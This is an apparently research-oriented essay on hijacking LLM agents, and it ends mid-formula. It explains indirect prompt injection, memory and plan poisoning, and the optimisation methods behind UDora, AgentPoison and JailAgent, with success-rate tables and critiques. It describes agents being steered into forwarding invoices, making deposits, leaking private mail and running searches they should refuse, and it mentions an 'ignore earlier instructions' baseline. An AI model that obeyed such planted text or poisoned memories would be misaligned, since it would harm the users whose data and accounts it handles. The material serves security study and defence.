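# Red-teaming LLM agents by hijacking their reasoning

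## How an AI agent reasons before it acts, and where an attacker can enter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop and gives it tools, which are functions for jobs like searching the web, reading a file or sending an email. The model chooses a tool call, ordinary software runs it, the result comes back as more text, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. Before each call, the model commonly writes a few sentences about what the user wants, what the last result showed and what to do next. These sentences are usually called the reasoning trace or the chain of thought.

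Because the trace comes before the action, someone who can influence the trace may be able to influence the action. Researchers investigate this by red-teaming, which means attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped to analyse a large public contest to hijack agents. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model. Each model faced roughly 19,000 attempts on average, so the result shows that none was immune but not how often an ordinary attack succeeds. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

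### One request, step by step

For example, a user might ask an assistant with access to a mailbox to summarize today's messages. The model reads the request and the developer's standing instructions, then writes a thought that it needs the messages received since midnight. Next it writes an action, a call to the mail-search tool with today's date. The software runs the search and returns an observation, which lists a lunch invitation, a newsletter and an invoice. The model reads everything so far and writes another thought, that the invoice has an attachment and the summary should include the amount due. It calls the tool that opens attachments, reads the figure, notes that nothing is left to open, and writes the summary.

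*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this alternation of thought, action and observation. In earlier chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasoned to an answer without interacting with the outside world, so an early factual error could affect all the reasoning after it. In the paper's notation, an agent at step t has a context cₜ, the record of observations and actions so far, and draws its next action from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a probability distribution over actions given that record. ReAct adds language to the set of possible actions. A thought extends the context to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), which the model reads at the next step, but it has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation.

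So a thought's only function is to affect what comes later. Yao and colleagues see this as useful for supervision, because a person can correct an agent mid-task by editing its thoughts. An attacker who could make the same edits could also steer the agent.

A bad observation can disrupt an agent's reasoning even without an attacker. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They attributed 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

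### Everything arrives as one sequence

Software joins the user's request, the text of the invoice and the mailbox assistant's own notes into one string, with no separate channel for each, and splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words). *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists user input, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), memory and feedback from the environment as typical inputs. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls the combined text a "unified input" and treats the weakness as a new case of a very old computer security problem, the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

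Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, identify the same problem and review attempts to fix it. Developers can put reserved markers between instructions and data, and train the model to ignore commands in the data. Both measures help against some attacks, but a marker is just more tokens in the sequence, and it works only to the extent that the model has been trained to follow it.

The model then writes its output one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Fixating on Prompts*, give the standard expression for an output y that follows an input x. Written out, it is

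P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the first fifty tokens of y are a thought and the next ten are a tool call, the probabilities of those ten depend on the thought. Once the mailbox assistant has written that the invoice needs opening, it becomes more likely to call the attachment tool and less likely to summarise immediately, even though nobody has altered the call itself. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unreal Thinking*, describe this as two steps. The model first generates its reasoning from the prompt, then generates its answer from the prompt and the reasoning together. Liu and colleagues describe a related pattern in models that make judgements, such as whether an email is spam. These models often write out their criteria before the verdict, which then depends partly on those criteria.

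The formula does not show how strongly the action depends on the trace. Chang and colleagues say they do not assume that the visible reasoning is a faithful account of the computation inside the model. In *ReAct*, including thoughts raised scores only slightly. With PaLM-540B, a Google model of 2022, the full format scored 27.4% on HotpotQA against 25.7% for a version without thoughts, and 60.9% against 58.9% on a fact-checking test. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the format's success in tasks such as a text-based game to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the particular content of the thoughts.

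That critique concerns where good performance comes from. An attack can work even if the trace is not faithful, as long as changing the earlier text changes the later action. The critique still sets a standard of proof, because a study that finds a strange trace alongside a strange action has not shown that the trace caused the action. To show that, researchers have to change the trace, hold everything else fixed and compare the resulting actions.

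### Where outside text gets in

The most obvious entry point is the user's request, and the attacker may be the user. *UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) tests this case by adding an optimised string to a harmful request so that the agent carries out the request instead of refusing. A user can also deliver an attack unknowingly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) describes an exploit in which someone copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot, along with a hidden instruction that was copied with the text.

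Greshake and colleagues are better known for an attack that needs no help from the user, which they named indirect prompt injection. The attacker places text in data that the system will later retrieve, and the model receives that text as an observation. The text might be on a web page that a search retrieves, and it can be invisible to human readers. To attack the mailbox assistant, the attacker can simply send an email. Greshake and colleagues compare processing such untrusted text to running unknown code on a computer.

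Observations should have the least authority over what an agent does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) ranks authority in a typical deployment from developer to operator, user and then environment, but finds that most agents in effect give text from the environment a high degree of trust. Tool results usually return to the context with nothing to mark them as less reliable than the rest of it.

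An attacker can also enter through stored memory. If the mailbox assistant keeps notes between sessions on which senders matter and how long the user likes summaries to be, a false note saved on Monday can shape a summary on Friday. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an injection could persist by having the agent copy it into memory. Chu explains that such an attack is hard to trace because the harmful write looks like an ordinary save, the later read looks like an ordinary lookup, and no single session contains evidence of both.

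The stored plan is another place an attacker can enter. An assistant with a week's backlog might write itself a list of steps and consult it before each action. The agent weighs text in an email against the user's request when choosing its next step, but an item on the list looks like a decision it has already made. Chu's survey attributes the trust problem at this point to the agent treating its own reasoning as ground truth, and adds that small deviations at each step of a long plan can compound into large ones.

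These entry points require different levels of access. An attacker can send an email without any special access, but needs write access to alter a memory store or a saved plan directly. Without write access, the attacker must first use an injection to make the agent save the text itself. A high success rate against a plan that the experimenters edited by hand therefore doesn't show how an outsider could change that plan.

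Surveys disagree on how much the location of an attack matters. Gan and colleagues sort threats only by whether they come from the input or the model, because a hijack that starts in the user's message and one that starts in a database both end up as input to the same model. Chu sorts them by system layer, arguing that defences are specific to layers, and proves that a control that reads only one layer gains no power to detect an attack confined to another. The proof is sound, but it is close to true by definition because it assumes the attack stays confined to a layer the control doesn't read. Text in an agent seldom stays in one layer. The model may paraphrase an email in a thought and then save the thought to memory, where a memory filter might catch it. Chu's classification is still more useful for working out what an attacker must control.

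### Changing the goal and changing the reasoning

In goal hijacking, the agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's. For example, a message in the mailbox might make the assistant drop the summary and forward the invoice to a stranger. This falls under what NIST calls "agent hijacking", which is indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with the user's request could detect the mismatch.

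Reasoning hijacking targets the steps, criteria or plan an agent uses to reach a decision. Liu and colleagues define it narrowly: the explicit task instruction is unchanged, no injected text directly commands a particular answer or a change of task, and the final label differs from the one the model would have given on clean input. Suppose the user asks the mailbox assistant to flag spam, and a message contains a false rule about what counts as spam. The assistant still flags spam but does so incorrectly, and a monitor that looks for a change of task doesn't detect the attack. The definition fits classification well, but it fits tasks such as writing a summary or making a purchase less well because they have no single clean label to compare against. It also excludes attempts that fail to change the label.

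In *UDora*, Zhang and colleagues use the phrase differently, for attacks that steer the trace toward a tool or item the attacker has chosen. A shopping agent, for example, might buy a particular product whatever its category or price. The user's purpose is often lost, and Liu and colleagues would count many of these cases as goal hijacking carried out through the trace. Mao and colleagues use the phrase for attacks that leave the user's prompt unchanged and work through the agent's memory. Their stated aim is to make the agent take unintended actions but still reach the correct final result, which is nearly the opposite of the changed label that Liu and colleagues require. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) defines hijacking even more broadly, as manipulation of the agent's action plan, including changes to the order of its tasks.

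I don't expect these usages to converge soon, so I use the phrase broadly here, whether or not the stated task changes. Readers comparing results from different studies need to check what each one counted.

Two other lines of work share the name. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a jailbreak that uses long reasoning to weaken a model's safety refusals. Chang and colleagues study a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and a trigger later switches on.

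### What the attacker has, and what counts as success

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can read, can change and wants. Chu's version also covers whether the attacker strikes once or keeps up a campaign. For the mailbox, a modest threat model would describe an outsider who wants the invoice, can send messages but cannot see the assistant's replies, and tries once.

NIST (2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system, using definitions written for predictive systems such as classifiers. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker has little or none but may be able to send queries and see the outputs. White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and the reason NIST gives for running them is to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

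An attacker's access can differ from one part of an agent to another, so a single label such as "black-box" would leave out most of the detail. Mao and colleagues give their attacker white-box access to the memory store but not to the core model, whose behaviour the attacker estimates with a local substitute. Zhang and colleagues assume access to the whole model in their main setting, and to the probabilities of the output tokens when they attack real agents. Liu and colleagues' attacker can only append text to the data, but has labelled examples and a second model to compose that text with.

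Studies usually measure the outcome by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack achieved what the study defines as success. In NIST's hijacking tests, the agent had to complete the attacker's task, so an attack failed if the agent only deviated from its original task. Liu and colleagues measure the fraction of initially correct answers that the attack made wrong. If a filter labels 900 of 1,000 emails correctly and an attack flips 450 of those labels, the ASR by their definition is 450/900, or 50%. Dividing by all 1,000 emails gives 45%. Counting every wrong label after the attack, including the 100 that were already wrong, gives 55%.

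The success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. NIST's tests used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the absolute rates are dated, but the differences between them are still informative. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases on user tasks they had held back while developing it. In a separate set of five attacker tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each task.

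## Text optimised against the agent's own reasoning: UDora

NIST's red-teamers raised their success rate by developing new attacks for one model. An attacker with a copy of the model can automate the search for such attacks. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG appends a string of tokens to a request that a chatbot would normally refuse, then changes the string one token at a time until the chatbot becomes likely to comply. The finished string usually looks like gibberish.

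The search needs a target text whose probability it can raise. Zou and colleagues wanted a string that worked on many requests, and a complete harmful answer would fit only one, so they chose an opening phrase in which the model agrees to do what the user asked. Their intuition was that a model will probably go on to comply if agreement is its most likely opening. For a request x, an added string s and the fixed opening y*, GCG searches for the s that maximises log P(y* | x, s).

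Tokens are discrete, so the search can't adjust s by small amounts. The gradient estimates how the objective would respond to a change at each place in the string, and the search uses these estimates to shortlist replacement tokens. It then tests a batch of them on the model, keeps the best and repeats. Zou and colleagues optimised a string on two open Vicuna models and found that it also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

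### Why a fixed opening suits agents badly

Zhang and colleagues see two problems with using GCG against agents in the ReAct format. Developers train or prompt these agents to reason first, so a reply is unlikely to begin by announcing the attacker's action. The style of the reasoning also varies with the model, the system prompt and the task, so no single hand-written opening suits them all.

The difficulty is easier to see with the trace written into the formula. If r is a reasoning trace and a is the action the attacker wants,

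P(a | x, s) = Σᵣ P(r | x, s) × P(a | x, s, r)

The sum runs over every trace the agent might write, but GCG raises the probability of replies with one particular beginning. If the agent almost never begins that way, the search can greatly improve its objective and still leave nearly all the probability on traces that begin differently.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) aims its GCG attacks at the first words of the model's reasoning. It rejects aiming at the text after the reasoning as infeasible for models trained to reason at length, because their traces sometimes run past 1,000 tokens and the search would have to include the whole trace.

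### How UDora builds its target

UDora, the method of Zhang, Yang and Li, lets the agent write its normal reasoning, then edits that reasoning and uses the result as the search's target.

Suppose the mailbox assistant has to summarise today's messages, and an attacker wants it to call the tool that forwards mail. The attacker sends an email containing a string that has no effect yet, runs a copy of the assistant on this input, and records the reply and the probabilities the model assigned to tokens at each position. In the reply, the assistant says the summary should cover the invitation, the newsletter and the invoice. Software finds the places in the reply where the forwarding tool's name would fit best and replaces the words there with the name. A search like GCG's then changes the string in the email to make the name more probable in those places. The attacker discards the edited reply,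 runs the assistant again with the new string, and repeats the process on the new reply. This continues until the assistant calls the tool in an unedited reply or the search budget runs out.

The edited reply stays on the attacker's machine. The assistant under attack reads the user's request and an email containing an odd string, then writes the entire reasoning trace itself. This distinguishes UDora from thought injection, in which the agent reads reasoning forged by someone else.

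The method needs a number for how well the name fits at each position. Computing the probability of the full name at every position would take a separate pass through the model for each one. Zhang and colleagues use a cheaper score, which they can calculate from the probabilities already recorded:

rⱼ(t) = (mⱼ + p̄ⱼ) / (|t| + 1)

Here t is the target name, |t| is its length in tokens and j is a position in the reply. mⱼ is the number of tokens from the start of the name that match the reply starting at position j. p̄ⱼ is the average probability the model gave to those tokens and the first unmatched token of the name. Dividing by |t| + 1 keeps the score between 0 and 1.

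Suppose a tool name is four tokens long. At one position, the first two tokens match, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the third doesn't match and has a probability of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the score is 2.6/5, or 0.52. At another position, nothing matches and the first token has a probability of 0.05, so the score is 0.05/5, or 0.01. Because p̄ⱼ can't exceed 1, one more matched token always adds at least as much to the score as any improvement in probability. p̄ⱼ therefore mainly ranks positions with the same number of matches.

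The scoring stops at the first mismatch because the model computed each recorded probability given the words the agent had written so far, and those words match the name only up to that point. Later probabilities apply to the continuation of the agent's sentence and carry no information about the rest of the name. Zhang and colleagues average the probabilities instead of multiplying them so that the score depends less on the length of the name.

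A tool's name can also score well for reasons unrelated to the planted string, for instance because the user has just mentioned the tool. *OTora* (2026), which builds on UDora, therefore adds a term that measures how much attention (the model's internal weighting of earlier tokens) the model gives the string while producing the matching words. Unlike UDora, *OTora* aims to waste an agent's time and tool budget without spoiling its answer.

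### One position at a time, or all at once

An attacker can place the name at several points in the trace. UDora picks the set of non-overlapping positions with the highest total score, then proceeds in one of two modes.

In sequential mode, UDora keeps the name wherever the agent already writes it in full and adds the best remaining positions one at a time. In joint mode, it fills every chosen position at once. This is risky because language models tend to repeat what they have just read. Once the edited trace contains the name, later copies become more likely whether or not the string in the email has any effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a later position only if the candidate string would make the agent write the name in full at every earlier one.

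Sequential mode did better on the shopping benchmark, and joint mode did better on the benchmark of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sequential mode suits long reasoning and joint mode suits short replies. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and on a third benchmark the better mode depended on the model.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, supply some theory that helps to explain why an edited trace is a sensible target. Let p(y | x, s) be the probability of a reply y, and let ψ(y) measure how far the reply serves the attacker. In the simplest case ψ is 1 if the reply makes the attacker's tool call and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[ψ] is the attack's success rate. Now define a second distribution that weights each reply by ψ:

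π(y | x, s) = p(y | x, s) ψ(y) / E[ψ]

Treating the tokens of s as continuous quantities, differentiate log E[ψ] with respect to s. The result is the gradient of Σ p(y | x, s) ψ(y), divided by E[ψ]. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, this becomes

∇ log E[ψ] = Σ π(y | x, s) ∇ log p(y | x, s)

So the success rate improves fastest in the direction that makes replies drawn from π more likely. With the 0-or-1 version of ψ, π is the agent's own distribution of replies restricted to those in which it makes the bad call, so the ideal target is what this agent would write on the rare occasions when it makes that call.

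An attacker usually can't sample such replies, because the agent almost never produces them at the start. A hand-written opening approximates them poorly. A real trace with the tool's name inserted is probably closer, although the insertion can still create a sentence the agent would never produce. The identity holds only for the current string, so the target has to change as the string changes, and UDora updates it by resampling.

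### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues posted the paper in February 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The figures here come from the preprint. The main experiments used two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, both prompted in the ReAct format.

The InjecAgent benchmark tests indirect prompt injection by placing the attacker's instruction in the result of the agent's first tool call. Zhang and colleagues used 100 cases, half attempting direct harm, such as moving money, and half attempting to steal data. They appended the optimised string to the attacker's instruction.

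In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated online store for something the user has described. The researchers replaced one item in the search results with a product the user would not want and put the string in its title. They tested 15 cases of each of four kinds of unwanted product: those priced 1,000 to 10,000 times too high, those with the wrong attributes (such as the wrong brand), those from the wrong category, and those with both the wrong price and the wrong category. In AgentHarm, the user is the attacker. It contributed 176 test cases, built from 44 harmful requests in four versions each.

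Zhang and colleagues compared UDora with a hand-written attack and with GCG using a fixed opening. On InjecAgent and WebShop, the hand-written attack was a sentence telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. On AgentHarm, it was a template of rules that discourage refusal. The table gives average success rates in percent. "Better mode" is the higher of the sequential and joint results, and "union" is the result labelled "UDora (All)" in the paper.

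| Benchmark and model | No attack | Hand-written | GCG | UDora, better mode | UDora, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, Llama | 0 | 57 | 77 | 93 | 99 |
| InjecAgent, Ministral | 0 | 2 | 50 | 72 | 97 |
| WebShop, Llama | 0 | 8.5 | 15 | 56.75 | 61.75 |
| WebShop, Ministral | 0 | 28.25 | 51.75 | 81.75 | 91.5 |
| AgentHarm, Llama | 39.8 | 80.7 | 60.8 | 89.2 | 97.7 |
| AgentHarm, Ministral | 81.8 | 66.5 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 |

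Two of these averages, the 57% and the 72%, are each two points lower than the mean of their two categories. The decimals in the WebShop results also imply more precision than 60 cases can give. UDora's 13% on Llama when both price and category were wrong was two cases out of 15.

The results partly support the argument about fixed openings. GCG did badly with Llama on WebShop, where the agent compares several products before it acts. It did very well with Ministral on AgentHarm, where Zhang and colleagues noticed that the model tended to write the tool call immediately, even when told to reason first. With no reasoning before the tool call, a fixed opening was enough. But Ministral also carried out 81.8% of those requests with no attack at all, so its AgentHarm results can't be used to compare the methods. GCG's 77% with Llama on InjecAgent is also hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning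 agents defeat fixed openings in general.

### What the 99% counts

Zhang and colleagues ran UDora in eight settings, combining two modes with one, two, three or four positions for the name. The union counts a case as a success if any of the eight settings succeeded. GCG's 77% does not combine results in this way.

The preprint lists all eight results for InjecAgent with Llama: 92%, 91%, 89% and 88% for the four sequential settings, and 81%, 75%, 81% and 75% for the four joint settings. The 93% in the table is higher than any of these because it combines the direct-harm figure from the run with four positions and the data-theft figure from the run with one position.

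UDora leads GCG by 22 points counting the union of its eight settings, and by 15 points with the best single setting. Even the 15-point lead is slightly inflated, because the researchers could identify the best setting only after seeing all eight results on the test cases. The eight settings average 84%, seven points above GCG, and two of the joint settings scored below GCG.

The union is the more relevant number for a worst-case estimate, because an attacker with a private copy of the agent could run all eight settings and deploy whichever string worked. But the comparison with GCG is unfair. Extra attempts help any method, as NIST's repeated attempts at the same tasks showed. A fair test would also have given GCG eight runs, with different starting strings.

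Zhang and colleagues interpret the gain from the union as evidence of "minimal overlap" between the two modes' successful attacks, but this cannot be true of the cases each mode won. If one mode wins 92 of 100 cases and the other wins 81, they must share at least 73 wins, and they differ in the small group of cases each one loses.

The preprint's text also claims a 46.9% improvement over GCG on AgentHarm with Llama. However, the reported rates are 97.7% for UDora and 60.8% for GCG, a difference of 36.9 points, or about 61% in relative terms. The 46.9% figure is probably a typing error. UDora's best single setting scored 89.2%, 28.4 points above GCG but only 8.5 above the hand-written template, which needs no search or access to the model.

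### Which cases, and what counted as a success

Zhang and colleagues selected 100 InjecAgent cases in which the agent had ignored the attacker's instruction when it appeared without any added text, which explains the zeros in the "no attack" column. The full benchmark has 1,054 cases per setting, according to *IterInject* (2026), a later study of injection attacks.

Filtering of this kind makes sense for studying what optimisation adds, but the resulting rates don't apply to the whole benchmark. If the bare instruction already succeeded in half of all cases, UDora's 92% on the remainder would become 96% overall and GCG's 77% would become 88.5%, halving the gap between them.

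Success on InjecAgent meant that the agent chose the attacker's tool for its next call. Data theft in this benchmark takes two steps, one to fetch the data and one to send it out, and the experiment covered only the first. A 96% success rate at "data stealing" therefore means that the agent chose the tool to fetch the data in 96% of cases. The success criteria on the other benchmarks were similarly lenient. On WebShop, the agent only had to click on the planted item. On AgentHarm, it had to call the target tool without refusing, although the full tasks involve between two and eight tools.

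In one published example, the description of a code repository contained the attacker's hidden instruction to book a medical appointment. After optimisation, the agent called the appointments tool but only asked for a list of existing appointments, which counts as a success under the study's definition.

### Does the attack work through the reasoning?

Some of UDora's examples fit its title's description of hijacking agents' reasoning. In one, a user asks whether a colleague is free on a certain afternoon, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to make a deposit. At first the agent writes that the deposit message looks unrelated and ignores it. By the end of the optimisation, it reasons, badly, that it should make sure the calendar event isn't really a deposit request, and it calls the deposit tool to check. In a WebShop example, the planted product costs $22,050.21, but the agent's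 trace gives its price as $15.99, well within the user's budget.

In the appointment example, by contrast, the agent's thought just before the call restates the user's request for repository details and doesn't mention appointments. Xu and colleagues show a similar case with a method descended from UDora, where the agent clicks on a coffee product while writing that the item isn't the heavy-duty cable the user wanted. In both cases the string seems to have changed the action without changing the reasoning that was supposed to produce it.

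The reply that UDora edits includes both the agent's thought and the line naming the action, and the name can be inserted in either. Some of UDora's advantage over GCG may therefore come from fitting its target to the agent's output format, with the reasoning playing little part. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of positions and the mode, but neither comparison separates the effect of the format from that of the reasoning. Comparing insertions only in the thoughts with insertions only in the action line would be a better test. The experiments show that text optimised against an agent's whole reply can redirect its tool calls, but they don't establish how often this happens through the reasoning.

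### The access an attacker needs

The benchmark attacks were white-box. UDora needs gradients to choose replacement tokens and probabilities to score positions, so the attacker must have the model's weights. Because the search runs on the agent's reply to a specific input, the attacker also needs that input, including the system prompt and the user's request. Someone who plants text on a public web page would rarely know the system prompt or the request and would have to guess them.

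Zhang and colleagues also attacked two deployed products to which they had less access. The first was an email assistant built with Microsoft's AutoGen toolkit on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had no gradients for it and used only the token probabilities that OpenAI's service returned. Emails containing their optimised text got the assistant to disclose the contents of the user's recent messages or personal profile information, although its instructions told it to keep such information private. The second was Sonar, Perplexity's web search agent. Strings the researchers had optimised on Llama for AgentHarm also worked on Sonar, which then ran searches that it should have refused.

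Both demonstrations show that the attack can succeed outside a benchmark, but neither comes with a success rate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a service which returns only text, without probabilities, can undermine the method. In any case, the outsider who sends the email never sees the victim's assistant at work, so they have to optimise the text beforehand on a close copy.

The Sonar result depends on transfer, meaning that a string optimised on one model works on another. Later evidence on transfer is less favourable to the attacker than the 2023 results. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG strings on eight target models and found that they transferred within a model family but not between families, especially against frontier models. The study didn't test UDora, so this limit may not fully apply to it. Still, the Sonar result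 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely Sonar's model was related to Llama.

White-box access may not give the strongest attack. The same study compared GCG with TAP, a black-box method in which a second language model helps search for better attacks, on the AgentDojo benchmark. TAP did significantly better without seeing the target's weights, particularly when the attacking model was capable. GCG may therefore not be the hardest baseline for a new attack to beat.

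### Re-runs in 2026

One other group has since run UDora on the same three benchmarks. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, with the same two models. The table again gives the better result from UDora's two modes, in percent.

| Benchmark and model | GCG, original | UDora, original | GCG, re-run | UDora, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, Llama | 77 | 93 | 30 | 46 |
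| InjecAgent, Ministral | 50 | 72 | 31 | 28 |
| WebShop, Llama | 15 | 56.75 | 0 | 18.33 |
| WebShop, Ministral | 51.75 | 81.75 | 6.67 | 28.33 |
| AgentHarm, Llama | 60.8 | 89.2 | 37.5 | 61.93 |
| AgentHarm, Ministral | 99.4 | 100 | 89.2 | 99.43 |

UDora mostly keeps its lead over GCG, but the absolute rates fall steeply. With Llama on InjecAgent, the lead is 16 points, close to the 15 points for the best single setting in the original. With Ministral on InjecAgent, the lead disappears.

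One likely cause is decoding, the way software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues optimised against greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so a given input always produces the same trace. Xu and colleagues drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, as many deployed systems do. The same input can then produce many different traces, and a string fitted to one may fail on another. But Zhang and colleagues also started from a string they had already optimised on a validation example, whereas Xu and colleagues seem to have started from meaningless filler. The two studies may also have selected different cases.

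GCG's fall from 77% to 30% is less surprising given how much its results vary elsewhere. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published results for GCG on one model and one benchmark that range from 23.7% to 88%. A method built on the same kind of search could easily vary as much. Xu and colleagues were also proposing a competitor to UDora, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

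The re-runs add a stronger baseline, REINFORCE-GCG, which keeps GCG's search but rewards replies that serve the attacker instead of targeting a fixed opening. On InjecAgent, it matched UDora at 47% with Llama and beat it by ten points with Ministral, scoring 38%. UDora was clearly better on WebShop. The AgentHarm results with Llama are inconsistent. Xu and colleagues give REINFORCE-GCG an average of 50.57%, but the four scores behind that average are identical to those listed for a UDora run in an appendix to the same paper. *Pair-Aware Optimization*, a companion paper by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports 75% for REINFORCE-GCG and 50.57% for UDora. The first paper probably has a copying error. If so, REINFORCE-GCG beat UDora on AgentHarm with Llama without splicing anything into the agent's trace.

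The companion paper also tested a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with its extended thinking mode switched off. UDora's success rate on InjecAgent was 3% in sequential mode and 5% in joint mode, and GCG's was 5%. The method that Xu and colleagues propose in *Pair-Aware Optimization*, which combines gradient-free and gradient-based search, succeeded in 34% of cases on Qwen3, so UDora's failure on a model is weak evidence that the model is safe. On Llama, the same method succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 48% for UDora.

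The re-runs are recent, but they use models from 2024 and 2025 with about eight billion parameters each. There appear to be no published results for UDora on a model released in 2026. There also appear to be none on a model with long reasoning switched on, which is the kind of agent that motivated the method.

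## Poisoned memory: JailAgent and the work it builds on

An attacker using UDora has to place an optimized string in something the agent is reading at that moment. Someone with access to the agent's memory can instead plant text weeks earlier for the agent to retrieve.

Many agents save a record of past tasks and consult the most similar ones before starting a new one. Developers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the same kind of lookup can return documents such as encyclopedia pages. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, describe a typical arrangement. The store holds pairs (k, v), where the key k is an earlier request and the value v is how the agent dealt with it. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a new request q arrives, software compares it with every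 key by cosine similarity:

sim(q, k) = E(q) · E(k) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(k)‖)

The score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The software puts the few highest-scoring pairs in the prompt as worked examples.

Suppose the mailbox assistant saves its summaries this way, and an attacker adds a false record in which the assistant forwarded every invoice to an outside address before summarising. When the user asks for today's summary, the lookup returns the false record because its key closely resembles the request. Models tend to follow the pattern of worked examples, so the assistant may write a thought that invoices should be forwarded first, and then forward them. The attacker hasn't changed the user's request, and today's emails contain nothing harmful.

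For this to work, the entry has to get into the store, the lookup has to return it, and the agent has to act on it:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

Many studies of poisoned memory measure only one or two of these factors, so their success rates can describe quite different events.

### BadChain and AgentPoison

Mao and colleagues describe BadChain (Zhen Xiang and colleagues, 2024) as an attack that adds a malicious reasoning step to the worked examples in a prompt, so that the model gives a harmful answer when a later query contains a trigger phrase. The attacker doesn't have to train the model or see inside it. In an agent with a memory, however, a similarity search first has to retrieve the corrupted examples, and BadChain doesn't optimise its trigger for that. When Chen and colleagues tried it on a health-records agent running GPT-3.5, one of their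 two retrieval set-ups returned the poisoned examples in only 11.2% of cases.

AgentPoison, their own attack, raised that figure to 98.9%. It searches for a trigger that moves any request containing it into a small, otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The attacker plants two to 20 entries whose keys contain the same trigger, so the lookup finds them for triggered requests and rarely for others. The attacker needs write access to part of the store and full access to an encoder to search for the trigger, although the triggers often worked on other encoders too. The trigger must also appear in the user's request, which an outsider can't easily arrange.

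### JailAgent's three stages

Mao and colleagues presented JailAgent at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. JailAgent uses words already in the user's request instead of an inserted trigger.

In the trigger extraction stage, software splits the request into noun and verb phrases and hides them one at a time to find out which matter most. Let L(x) = log P(y | x) be the log-probability of the reply y given the full request x. Hiding a phrase g changes this by

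ΔL(g) = L(x) − L(x without g)

A large drop means the reply depended on that phrase. JailAgent combines this with an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all the likely next tokens have moved:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

P and Q are the probabilities with and without the phrase, computed with the attacker's local substitute for the agent's model. The divergence can show a shift among the alternatives even when the original reply remains about as likely. JailAgent then repeats the test on single words within the highest-scoring phrases. For the mailbox assistant, hiding "today's messages" would probably change the reply far more than hiding "please".

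The next stage, which Mao and colleagues call reasoning hijacking, trains a ranker to prefer poisoned text. The training data pairs a poisoned response, generated automatically from the trigger words, with a harmless one from the real memory. A small network gives each a score, s⁺ for the poisoned text and s⁻ for the harmless text, and training minimises

−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

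The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the poisoned text scores 2 higher. After training, a language model generates several candidate texts and the ranker picks the one with the highest score.

The last stage, constraint tightening, aims to make the lookup return the poisoned entries. It represents the trigger words as embeddings and adjusts these to reduce a weighted sum of four losses. The particularity loss is the similarity between a trigger embedding and the nearest cluster of harmless entries, and reducing it moves the trigger away from memories that would compete with the poison. The clustering loss keeps the trigger embeddings close to their own average, so that they don't scatter across the space. The separability loss depends on what the lookup returns, and falls as poisoned entries make up more of the hits and harmless ones fewer. The margin loss requires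 the poison to win by a clear distance δ:

max(0, δ − (sim(e, poison) − sim(e, nearest harmless entry)))

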